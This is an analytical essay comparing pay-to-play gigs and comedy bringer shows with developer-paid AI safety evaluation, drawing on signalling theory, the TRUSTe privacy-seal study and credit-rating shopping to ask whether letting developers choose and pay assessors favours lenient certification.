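# Developer-Paid AI Safety Evaluation: Does It Select for Lenient Assessors?

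## Pay-to-play gigs and paid evaluations

In live music and comedy, pay-to-play means that performers pay for their place on a bill, either in cash or by bringing in paying customers. Many performers dislike it, and their main complaint is that it favours acts that can pay over acts that are good. The safety testing of artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn a similar complaint. Companies that develop AI systems can hire outside organisations to test those systems, certify them or list them as approved. Often the company chooses the tester and pays the fee, and critics fear that lenient testers will win the work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

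The gig trade is the simpler case. Its deals are short and its prices are public.

### How an act pays for a stage

The simplest form of pay-to-play is a cash payment. Dodgson, in *The Perils of Pay to Play at the Grassroots*, defines the practice as paying money up front to a promoter, the person who books the acts and puts on the show, to play that promoter's gig. The money usually buys tickets. Afton, a US booking company whose selling point is that it does not charge acts, gives the example of a band that must buy 40 tickets at their $10 face value. The band has then spent $400 and can sell the tickets, give them away or leave them unused. Herstand, in *Should You Pay To Play*, describes a variant that lets the band make a profit. The band buys 35 tickets at $7 each and resells them at $10, so it makes $105 if it sells them all and loses $145 if it sells ten.

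Other promoters take nothing in advance and bill the act afterwards for any shortfall in ticket sales. In *Spotlight on Pay to Play*, Flomberg, a journalist who also leads a tribute band, describes getting such an offer in June 2023. A company called Bridging The Music sent an unsolicited email offering the band a slot at a twelve-act show in Denver. The contract committed the band to selling 35 tickets at $22, not counting sales at the door, so it would owe $770 if it sold none. The band would keep all the money from its next batch of tickets and share the proceeds after that.

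Flomberg calculated how much the acts could make between them in an evening. The room holds 500 people, and twelve acts with a quota of 35 would have to sell 420 tickets to break even. That would leave 80 tickets for profit, worth $1,760 or about $146 an act. Jonah Lipsky, who runs the company, told Flomberg that acts with smaller followings got smaller quotas, of 10 to 20 tickets.

At higher levels of the music business, a lesser-known act or its record label pays the headliner for the opening slot, an arrangement called a tour buy-on. By Afton's reckoning, a buy-on at $500 a show costs $15,000 over 30 dates. Dodgson does not consider this strictly pay-to-play, and sees its appeal as the larger audience that a more established act draws.

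People in the trade disagree about which ticket-selling demands are acceptable. Dodgson thinks a promoter can fairly ask a band to try to sell tickets, but objects to making a place on the bill depend on hitting a number. Raise the Bar, a campaign by the United Musicians and Allied Workers, rules out any requirement to buy or pre-sell a minimum number of tickets. Houghton (2026) reports in *AFM, 110 Venues Join UMAW To End Merch Cuts, Pay-to-Play* that 110 venues in 32 US states had signed up to its terms by 2 December. Afton's own shows would not meet those terms, because Afton asks every act to sell at least 20 advance tickets, although it does not charge for unsold tickets.

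### Bringer shows

Comedy clubs run a version of pay-to-play called a "bringer", which The Comic's Comic defines as a stand-up show whose producer makes each comedian recruit a set number of paying customers before going on. SHECKYmagazine (2010) reprinted an advertisement for one in New Jersey that offered five to seven minutes on stage in front of a talent scout to comics who brought at least eight guests, "no exceptions". The organiser also wanted comics who had reached at least the level of emcee, so there was some test of skill in addition to the guest requirement.

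Chortle's *What do 'bringer' shows REALLY bring to the circuit?* (2012) describes how Comedy Virgins, a free-entry night in Stockwell, south London, turned away an established comedian because he could not bring a friend. Matthew Crosby had asked for a spot to work on material for a television recording, but the organisers said it would have to go to someone else. The rule applied regardless of how funny he was. Tom Clutterbuck, who defended the night, saw this as the rule's merit because everyone faced the same terms. The Chortle columnist, who had been to the night, found it friendly and credited its organisers with helping some regulars move on to professional work. Comedy Virgins asks performers in its booking terms to bring a friend, buy a drink and stay for the whole show.

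Chortle's *'They exploit comics'* (2013) reported on two more London nights. Get Up! Stand Up! in Shoreditch promised a paid ten-minute slot at a later show to any newcomer who brought five people. Naomi Hefter, who performed there, said that none of the acts had brought five and that the audience was all comedians, who "will laugh at anything because they want the laugh too". Hefter had come to test new jokes for an Edinburgh show, but laughter from that audience could not show whether they worked.

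The other night was a competition, the Golden Jester, which acts could enter free if they each brought at least one paying guest. Its organiser, Alan Sellers, said that the scoring reduced an act's vote by a percentage that depended on how many of its friends were in the audience. The previous year's winner, Paul David Collins, had brought one friend to each round. Collins thought the Golden Jester took fairness seriously, but he had been in other competitions where weaker acts with more supporters advanced ahead of stronger ones. One winner is weak evidence, but it suggests that a guest quota need not decide the result if the scoring corrects for it.

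### What the promoter earns

If a small show has six acts, and each must sell 20 tickets at $10 and pay for any it doesn't sell, the promoter is guaranteed 6 × 20 × $10 = $1,200 even if no strangers buy tickets. A skilled act that is new to the city and sells five tickets owes $150 for the other fifteen, while a weak act with 20 friends willing to buy tickets owes nothing. Skill reduces what an act owes only if it has already won the act a following, which a newcomer doesn't have.

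For the promoter, leaving aside tickets that acts sell beyond their quotas, the evening comes to:

profit = guaranteed income + walk-in income − costs

or, with *n* acts on the bill,

profit = *n* × *k* × *p* + *W*(*q*) − *C*

Here *q* is the quality of the bill, *W* is what people with no tie to any act spend on tickets and drinks, and *C* is the cost of the room, the staff and the advertising. Quality appears only in the walk-in term, *W*.

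A stranger's $10 is worth the same to a promoter with quotas as to one without, so a promoter with quotas still has some reason to want a good show. But the guarantee means a show can be worse before the promoter loses money. If costs are $900, the promoter with quotas makes $300 even when no strangers come, while a promoter who relies on door sales needs 90 paying customers to break even.

The guarantee also affects which of two acts gets the last slot. A weak act that accepts the quota is worth $200 for certain, while a better act that refuses it is worth as much only if its name on the poster sells 20 extra tickets, which few unknown acts can do. Quotas also take up capacity, and in Flomberg's example they left only 80 of 500 places for anyone else.

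Pay-to-play may also shrink the walk-in term, the only source of income that depends on quality. The Musicians' Union's *Pay to Play or Play for Pay?* (2019) argues that the booker has less motivation to advertise once the acts have bought their quotas, and that bills chosen purely for willingness to sell tickets tend to be ill-matched. Each band then plays to its own fans, few of whom stay for the others.

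A reader of Dodgson's article worked through a real London offer in the same way. Five support bands each had a quota of 37 tickets at £12, which came to £2,220. The reader guessed that the 600-capacity venue would cost about £2,000 to hire. If that guess is right, the support bands had covered the hire before the headliner sold any tickets.

Small contract details can create odd incentives, such as letting a venue earn more when a band narrowly misses its attendance target than when it meets it. Herstand writes that some venues in Los Angeles and New York pay a band nothing until it draws 35 people, then give it a share of all ticket sales, starting from the first ticket. At $10 a ticket and a 60% share, a band that draws 35 people earns $210 and leaves the venue $140, while a band that draws 33 earns nothing and leaves the venue $330.

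### The promoters' defence

Promoters answer that small shows lose money and that somebody has to bear the risk. Webster, in *Live Music 101 # 5*, places deals between artists and promoters on a scale where the promoter's risk rises as the artist's falls. At the pay-to-play end, the promoter takes little financial risk but may badly damage their reputation and lose trust. Herstand dislikes nearly every form of the practice but grants that a venue must pay for the door, sound, bar and heating even when nobody comes. In comedy, SHECKYmagazine's *NYC club seeks budding producers* points out that filling a big room any other way requires heavy spending on promotion. Big Ben Comedy's *Producing Your Own Show* concedes that a bringer rule attracts newer comics and might lower the quality of the show, but adds that having no audience lowers it too.

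Horace Trubridge, assistant general secretary of the Musicians' Union, conceded in CMU's *MU to debate Pay To Play at In The City* (2010) that some pay-to-play gigs earn the artist a decent sum, though he said the union would go on opposing deals that leave musicians out of pocket. Some musicians who pay are content. KeithM McClinton, a singer from Chicago, told Flomberg that he knew the Bridging The Music shows were pay-to-play, treated the ticket quota as a deposit on the room, expected no profit and made friends in Minneapolis. Ian Svagdis, a drummer from Boston, also valued the people he met backstage.

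All this justifies asking acts to share the risk, but it is a much weaker reason to let the charge determine who plays. Afton's terms show that a promoter can partly separate the two, by asking acts to sell at least 20 tickets and absorbing the loss when they fall short. But even at Afton, acts that draw well get the repeat bookings, so an act with no following is still at a disadvantage.

It is hard to say how much pay-to-play harms the quality of shows, because almost no one has measured it. Nearly all the evidence is testimony and trade commentary. Wood's *The Musicians’ Union encourages Fair Play from venues* recounts that the union wrote its guide to fair deals in 2012 after many complaints, but musicians who complain are not a representative sample of those who play. Afton sells an alternative to the deals it criticises. None of these accounts compares the acts on bills with quotas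 to the acts on bills without them.

*Valuing live music* (Webster, Brennan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed British musicians and found that two thirds of those who had worked unpaid for "exposure" believed it had not helped their careers. That result concerns unpaid work, not ticket quotas, and it doesn't measure how good the musicians were. The case that pay-to-play lowers quality therefore rests on the arithmetic and on stories like Crosby's. I would call it plausible but unproven, except that the arithmetic is hard to dispute when the room is small and few strangers come.

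### What AI evaluators do, and who can pay them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer controls it. An evaluator might give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or spend a week trying to get around its safeguards with prompts. Evaluators may also examine the company, including who can stop a release, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, and what the records show. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, from assurance professionals, who have experience of governance and internal controls, and thinks neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance.

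The evaluator also needs access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets to examine their models and in what form. "Black-box" access, which lets an outsider type inputs and read outputs but not see the model's internal workings, is not enough for many rigorous audits.

An *assessor* is any outside person or organisation that judges a product or firm, such as an external AI evaluator. A *certificate* is an assessor's public statement that a system or firm met a stated standard. For example, AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Desai describes a new joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, and includes quarterly retests of the agents.

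A *listing* is an entry in a public directory. The Raise the Bar campaign, a small-scale example, certifies venues that commit to its four rules and lists them in a directory that booking agents can search. In AI, a directory might list certified systems for buyers, or approved assessors for developers who want to hire one. Being listed in one of these directories is no evidence of belonging in the other.

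Different parties can pay for an evaluation. Under *developer-pays*, the developer being assessed chooses the assessor and pays the fee. The six companies' promise to hire auditors takes this form and carries out an accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour.

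A user can pay instead of the developer, as when a hospital commissions a test of a system before buying it. Governments can test with their own staff, hire contractors or give grants. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes these routes, along with development by AI companies, as ways to get new tests built.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Developers had carried out 68% of them internally. The outside evaluators got their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and in some cases from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

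### From the stage to the certificate

In the comparison with pay-to-play gigs, the developer is like the performer, since it pays and wants to appear before the public. The assessor is like the promoter. In some arrangements, a *marketplace operator*, a platform that brings developers and assessors together and earns money from one or both, also acts as a promoter. The users and regulators who rely on the result are the audience, and a certificate or listing is the slot on the bill.

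The promoter's equation applies to assessors with little change. An assessor's profit is its fees, plus any further income from a reputation for accuracy, minus the cost of testing. Accuracy increases income only through that reputation, and it raises costs because careful testing takes more hours. The promoter of a quota show, by contrast, doesn't necessarily have to pay more for a better band.

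The closest match to a ticket quota would be a marketplace that listed any AI safety evaluator that paid. None appears to be operating as of December 2026, although a small or recent one could easily have escaped notice. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* is the nearest in name, but it proposes a scheme that no one could enter by payment alone. A state would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against them. Developers would volunteer for the check and earn a seal of approval, and the state could withdraw the licence of a verifier that lost its independence from industry.

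Marketplace incentives could remain even if verifiers are licensed. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that under the leading proposals of this kind, licensed verifiers would compete to certify developers, and it objects that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest.

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. This in effect created an official list of approved assessors, with Scale AI as the only entry. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accreditation and a brokering service between outside evaluators and AI companies. Such a broker would do the job of a marketplace operator, and its behaviour would depend on who paid it.

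The analogy's most important limit concerns who does the choosing. *Buyer selection* determines which developers seek a certificate, and *assessor selection* determines which assessors gain or lose clients. Gigs illustrate buyer selection. A skilled newcomer put off by a $150 bill stays at home while a weak act with 20 friends turns up, and The Comic's Comic says that comedians with professional and business skills avoid bringers. This resembles adverse selection, in which worse types are more likely to take part because others cannot tell them from better ones.

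But nobody in these accounts picks a promoter for being a lenient judge, and a promoter who sells slots hardly judges at all. The nearest exception is the battle of the bands, where acts pay $200 or $300 to play a song or two before judges. Afton says it has seen prizes at these contests go to acts that were clearly not the best. Even there, acts pay for a chance to win and don't choose the judges.

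Developer payment selects for lenient AI assessors only if developers can compare assessors, form some idea of their likely verdicts and hire the more lenient one. In the forum thread *would more model evals teams be good*, one participant asked whether lenient evaluation teams would gain market share. Another found this plausible, and had estimated a roughly 10% chance that a group with much less demanding standards would outcompete a stricter one. Even if a client never threatens to leave, an assessor can face pressure to be lenient that a promoter with a ticket quota does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor may come to feel that future work, or continued access to the models, depends on favourable findings.

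Bargaining power also differs. Herstand attributes the bad deals in Los Angeles and New York to the number of bands. If one refuses, ten more are waiting, some of them not as good, so promoters can dictate terms. Venues in smaller cities have to offer better terms to attract bands that draw a crowd. In frontier AI, the scarce party is more likely to be the one that pays. Six large companies have promised to hire auditors, any of them would be a valuable client, and each controls access to its own models. An assessor therefore has less room to insist on its terms than a Los Angeles club owner does.

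A club audience can tell within a minute or two that an act is bad, and can leave, complain or stay away next time. Complaints sometimes work. After Herstand told the owner of a Minneapolis club what a pay-to-play promoter was doing in its name, the owner cancelled the promoter's next show. A user of a certified AI system cannot judge its safety so directly. A hazard that the assessor missed may appear only in a rare combination of circumstances, or may harm someone who has never heard of the certificate. It may also lie in material that the assessor never saw. To prevent developers from obtaining a pass by withholding information, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would allow verifiers to report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right.

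## Which developers buy a certificate

How much users should trust a certificate depends on how well the assessor tests and on which developers apply. A paid certificate may attract careful developers, who expect to pass and to profit from a good reputation, or developers with a weak reputation who hope to improve it.

### When paying is a good sign

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modeled a similar problem in hiring. An employer cannot tell more productive workers from less productive ones but can see how much education each has. The more productive workers produce 2 units of value and the others produce 1. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with an education level of at least 1.5 and a wage of 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. Because it raises the wage by 1, only the more productive workers get the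 education, and the employer can rely on it as a signal.

The signal works only because it is easier for better workers to acquire. If it were equally hard for better and worse workers, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

A flat fee for a certificate fails this condition because careless developers pay the same as careful ones. Testing can make a certificate cost careless developers more. Suppose an assessment costs $100,000 per attempt and developers keep trying until they pass. If careful developers pass 95% of the time and careless ones 60%, a certificate costs them on average about $105,000 and $167,000 respectively. If careless developers pass only 5% of the time, their average cost rises to $2 million. An assessor who charges only for passes removes this difference, leaving only the cost of fixing faults beforehand.

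A payment can also signal quality when everyone pays the same price. Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that an expensive advertising campaign can be informative even if the advertisements contain no information. Hertzendorf (1996) summarises the reasoning in *A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements*: a firm with a good product can afford to spend more on winning customers because it expects them to come back. Milgrom and Roberts (1984) formalised the idea in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, using a model in which repeat purchases are crucial.

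In Hertzendorf's example, an advertisement costs 1.1. A firm with a good product earns 4 if buyers believe the product is good and 2 if they believe it is bad. A firm with a bad product earns 2 and 1 respectively. Convincing buyers is therefore worth 2 to the good firm and only 1 to the bad firm, so only the good firm advertises.

The best argument for pay-to-play is that a good band can treat a $150 shortfall as an investment, because strangers who hear it may buy tickets next time, while a bad band will never earn the money back.

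The argument holds in AI safety only if customers find out after buying how safe a system is, and renew or leave accordingly. A company that runs an AI customer-service agent comes fairly close to meeting this condition. If the agent leaks account details or grants refunds it shouldn't, the company will probably notice within months and can cancel. The maker of a reliable agent can expect more renewals and so can afford a more expensive certificate. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) make the related argument that a higher price can help keep a seller honest when the seller depends on repeat business.

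The argument fails for a hazard that is very rare, or that falls on people who are not customers. Customers then renew at the same rate whether or not the developer took care, and the careless developer saves the cost of the safety work. The argument also requires customers to see how much the developer spent, which they can't tell from a logo on a website. Hertzendorf points out that when buyers see only part of a firm's advertising, a low-quality firm may be able to imitate a high-quality one cheaply.

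Search advertising offers some evidence on whether better sellers pay more. Animesh, Ramachandran and Viswanathan (2005), in *Quality Uncertainty And Adverse Selection In Sponsored Search Markets*, found that better firms bid more for advertisements when buyers could check the product before purchase, but lower-quality firms bid more when buyers could judge quality only through use, or not even then. This is some evidence against Nelson's argument, which is about products that people judge through use. Buyers often cannot judge the safety of an AI product even after using it.

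Buyers may also be suspicious of paid placement. In an experiment on eBay, Hui and Liu (2022) varied how prominently the site labelled advertisements, and concluded that shoppers disliked them. They also studied a glitch that removed a quality certificate from every listing, and found that certificates had reduced this dislike and increased advertising sales. A paid listing in a directory of AI systems might therefore not impress buyers on its own, but a certificate could still sway them, whether or not it was reliable.

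### Who applies and who passes

This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice to apply combines with the quality of testing. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 developers are sound, meaning that their systems meet the standard, and the other 200 are unsound. Assessors pass 95% of sound applicants and 60% of unsound ones. The 60% is the *false pass rate*, the share of systems below the standard that an assessor passes.

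If every developer applies, 760 sound developers and 120 unsound ones get certificates, so 760 of the 880 certified developers, or 86%, are sound. Even this lax test improves slightly on the 80% a buyer would assume without it.

Now suppose only 40% of sound developers apply, against 90% of unsound ones. This could happen if customers already trust most sound developers, who would then gain few sales from a certificate. The assessors pass 304 of the 320 sound applicants and 108 of the 180 unsound ones. The probability that a certified developer is sound is then 304/412, or 74%, which is below the base rate, so a buyer would do better to pick a developer without a certificate.

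| Who applies | False pass rate | Certified developers that are sound | Uncertified developers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 86% | 33% |
| 40% of sound, 90% of unsound | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| 40% of sound, 90% of unsound | 5% | 97% | 72% |

In the last row the same developers apply, but the assessors pass only 9 of the 180 unsound applicants, and the certificate becomes highly informative. The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds:

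odds that a certified developer is sound = odds before certification × (share of sound developers that apply ÷ share of unsound developers that apply) × (pass rate of sound applicants ÷ pass rate of unsound applicants)

The odds before certification are 800 to 200, or 4. Bad buyer selection multiplies them by 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. The lax test then multiplies them by only 1.6, which is too little to bring them back to 4, while the strict test multiplies them by 19. With these applicants, the odds after certification are above 4 as long as the false pass rate stays below about 42%.

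Strict testing can therefore make up for bad selection among buyers, even when it also fails some sound developers. If the strict assessors passed only 70% of sound applicants, 96% of certified developers would still be sound. The example probably understates the benefit, because an unsound developer with a 5% chance of passing has much less reason to apply.

### The web's privacy seals

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether less trustworthy websites were more likely to buy certification. Many sites in the 2000s displayed a seal from a private certifier to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Edelman checked about half a million of the most visited sites, as ranked by a large US internet provider, against the certifiers'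 member lists to see which had seals.

Edelman assessed how the sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software inspected sites automatically. The software entered a different single-use email address into each web form and counted the messages that followed. It downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

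SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the sites without TRUSTe's seal. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. Another possible explanation was that certified sites tend to be complex, and complex sites have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore reran the analysis on only the sites with web forms or downloads. The association was weaker among those sites but still significant at the 5% level.

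TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy as a group as their number grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he had to assume that sites had not changed. Judging by the 2006 figure, the gap between certified and uncertified sites was narrower across TRUSTe's whole membership than among its most visited sites.

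Hundreds of sites renewed their seals every year, and they could check whether a seal paid off by showing it to a random selection of visitors. Yet if a seal is a bad sign, visitors should learn to ignore it and sites should stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly, so later, less trustworthy members can benefit from the reputation that trustworthy early members built, and other visitors may never learn.

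When the first version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site had to change something before it got the seal. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool, but said it was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had named four bad sites. TRUSTe said that two had left the programme and that it had listed a third, FunWebProducts, by mistake. It said the fourth was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new programme.

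The objection about SiteAdvisor has some merit. Edelman concedes that a site could send its registrants hundreds of emails a week and still satisfy TRUSTe's rules. The seal may have accurately shown that a site met TRUSTe's narrow standard, while visitors took it as a general sign of good conduct. An AI certificate could mislead in the same way if, for example, it covered only a company's data security but customers thought it covered the model's behaviour.

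TRUSTe's other points weaken the finding less. Edelman responds in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held the seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that both had behaved badly all along. The mistaken listing of FunWebProducts appears to have covered six sister sites too. Even if all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them would leave 43 untrustworthy sites out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

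Edelman could see which sites held seals but not which had applied. TRUSTe rejected 12% of applicants, and if its checks were any better than chance, they removed untrustworthy sites at a higher rate than trustworthy ones. The share of untrustworthy sites among applicants must then have been higher than 5.4%, the share among seal holders. On SiteAdvisor's measure, at least, the problem began with who applied, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to correct it.

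TRUSTe's best point may be that every site had to make changes. If those changes were substantial, certification could have improved its members while leaving them worse than average, and Edelman's comparison would not show the improvement. But there is reason to doubt that TRUSTe demanded much of its members. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe later paid $200,000 to settle a complaint with the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). Most of those years came after Edelman's data, so the settlement is only indirect evidence about the sites in the study.

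A rival seal, BBBOnline, did better than TRUSTe. Run by the Better Business Bureau, it charged up to $7,000 a year, not much less than TRUSTe, but required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy. That fits the lesson of the worked example, since the two seals charged similar fees but made different checks. But the result rests on very few sites and is not statistically significant. The ordinary rate of 2.5% would have produced about seven untrustworthy sites. Among complex sites, Edelman's printed estimate is in the opposite direction, also without significance, although Edelman writes that the better result holds.

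BBBOnline's checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new applicants. The bureau checked the roughly fifty thousand members of its separate reliability seal less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Certifiers may also limit what buyers learn without lowering their standards. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that can observe quality and decides what to publish. In a range of settings, the certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and it can still capture much of the gain from trade.

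A simplified example shows why. Suppose that products' values to buyers are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and that only the sellers know what each product is worth. The certifier charges just under $50 and publishes only the names of the sellers who paid. If buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless, every seller has to pay. A certified product then sells for the average value, $50, and nearly all of that goes to the certifier.

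If the certifier published each product's exact value, the seller of a $30 product would refuse to pay $50 for a certificate. Only the better half of sellers would pay that fee, and no other fee would raise more. The certifier's income would fall from almost $50 per seller in the market to $25. Sellers in this example buy the certificate because buyers would be suspicious of a product without one, even though buyers learn nothing from seeing one. If some products were harmful, the certifier would need the minimal standard to exclude them and keep buyers' trust.

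A sole certifier of AI developers would have a similar reason to publish passes but not scores. Product labels show the same pattern. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary US Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance met a standard, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives expected energy use and cost. Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, typically keeps exact results confidential.

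Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Even a little information may be better than none, since a later model in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that the seller makes better products when there is a certifier, though not as good as if buyers were fully informed.

However, competition between certifiers does not necessarily make rejections public. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, modelled sellers who can apply first to a demanding certifier and, if it rejects them, to an easier one. Their main example is academic journals. An author may try a top journal first and then less selective ones, and almost no journal publishes the names of authors it rejects. No individual seller wants to risk a public rejection, so a demanding certifier that announced rejections would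 lose applicants to one that did not.

If most sellers apply to the more demanding certifier first, buyers suspect that anyone with the easier certificate has already failed elsewhere. That makes applying directly to the easier certifier less attractive, so even more sellers try the demanding one first. A rule that made rejections public could break this cycle, and in the model it never leaves sellers worse off. Its effect on buyers is less clear, because some sellers would stop risking the demanding test and buyers would not learn which of them could have passed it. Farhi and colleagues add that the case for making rejections public is stronger if buyers are naive, as some of the people who trusted web seals seem to have been.

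They trace the secrecy to sellers choosing their certifiers, not to sellers paying them. When they worked through a version in which buyers pay the fee, rejections still stayed hidden. Changing who pays for an AI assessment might therefore do little to expose failed ones if developers still picked the assessor.

### Sound developers who cannot pay

In the strict version of the worked example, 496 sound developers do not get a certificate. Only 16 of them applied and failed, and the other 480 never applied. Some of the 480 may not have needed a certificate, and others may not have been able to afford one.

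A fixed fee is hardest on small developers. A $100,000 assessment would take 20% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $500,000, but 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. A university group that gives its model away has no revenue to cover the fee. Whether a developer buys a certificate therefore depends partly on its wealth, and a careless company with generous investors can easily afford one.

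These developers may lose more than the sales a certificate would have brought. Before certification, a buyer who knew nothing about a developer would have judged it 80% likely to be sound. Under strict testing, that likelihood drops to 72% for a developer without a certificate, even if the developer has changed nothing. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can make the market for uncertified products collapse altogether, and that most of the harm in their model comes from such market effects rather than the direct cost of certifying.

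Stricter tests make this worse because lacking a certificate looks more suspicious when a certificate is stronger evidence of safety. Under the lax test, developers without a certificate were the safer choice.

In Spence's model, an accurate signal can even leave everyone worse off. If half the workers belong to each group and employers ignore education, everyone earns the average wage of 1.5. Once employers start to rely on education, unproductive workers earn 1, and productive workers are left with 1.25 after paying for their studies. A safety assessment should do better because it can find faults for the developer to fix, but the same criticism applies to any part of the fee that buys only reassurance.

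Charging smaller developers less would help. Both web seals set their fees "up to" a maximum, so smaller sites presumably paid less. But a company of ten people can release a model that takes as long to test as a large company's. If the assessor charges the small company less, someone else has to cover the difference or the assessor has to do less testing.

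## How a developer's choice of assessor favours leniency

A developer that decides to buy a certificate must then choose an assessor, and this choice can favour leniency in three ways. The developer can shop, by trying several assessors and publishing only the most favourable verdict. It can switch, by leaving an assessor that fails it. An assessor that fears losing the developer as a client can also cater to it, by lowering the standard in advance. Shopping and switching produce lenient results even if every assessor is honest.

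Most of the theory comes from economists who study credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Since the 1970s the borrower, known as the issuer, has usually chosen the agency and paid the fee. Research on this arrangement grew after 2007, when many securities with the agencies' top grade collapsed. Most of these securities were "structured" products, which bundle mortgages or other loans and give investors a claim on the bundle.

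### Shopping among honest assessors

*Assessor shopping* means trying several assessors, or learning their likely verdicts, and publishing only the most favourable result. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that it can bias published ratings even if no agency is biased. In their model, each agency studies a security and reports its honest estimate, which may be too high or too low. The issuer sees the estimates and decides which to publish. Investors don't account for the ratings they haven't seen. The agencies' estimates are right on average, but the published ratings are too high because the issuer has discarded the low ones.

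The effect can be large. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of passing a certain unsafe AI system, independently of the others. The chance that three assessors all fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so a developer that tries three has a 49% chance of at least one pass. With five assessors the chance is 67%. In general,

chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

where *f* is each assessor's false pass rate and *n* is the number of assessors.

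The same effect applies to scores as to passes. If the assessors' errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, the best of three independent scores exceeds the true score by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If three assessors whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 tested a system that deserves 70 out of 100, the best score, which the developer would publish, would typically be 78 or 79.

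A buyer who knew how many assessors the developer had tried could correct for this, but the buyer can't tell that from the certificate alone. Suppose all 800 sound developers and 200 unsound ones in the earlier market apply, and each assessor passes 95% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones. If every developer gets one attempt, 95% of certified developers are sound. That share falls to 89% if each can make up to three attempts, and to 86% with up to five.

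The cost of repeated attempts may not deter a developer. At the earlier price of $100,000 an attempt, a developer with a 20% chance of passing would spend $500,000 on average, which one large contract could repay. Shopping for credit ratings was even cheaper, because an issuer typically paid an agency only if it wanted the rating published (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010, *The Credit Ratings Game*). The paper quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledging that a lot of shopping went on and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

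Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp argue that shopping became a serious problem only in the 2000s because securities became more complex. Agencies that rate a simple bond will reach almost the same answer, so the issuer gains little by approaching several. Their honest estimates differ more on a complicated product. In the example of the system that deserves 70, the gain from three attempts would fall from 8.5 points to 1.7 if the standard deviation were 2 instead of 10. AI evaluation looks more like rating a complicated product, because methods are new and two competent assessors may test different things.

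These figures assume that the assessors err independently. If they all run the same public test and miss the same hazard, a second or third opinion gives the developer no extra chance of a mistaken pass. If the three assessors reach the same verdict half the time and judge independently the rest of the time, the chance that an unsafe system gets at least one pass falls from 49% to 34%. For scores, a correlation of 0.75 between the assessors' errors halves the expected gain, from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.42.

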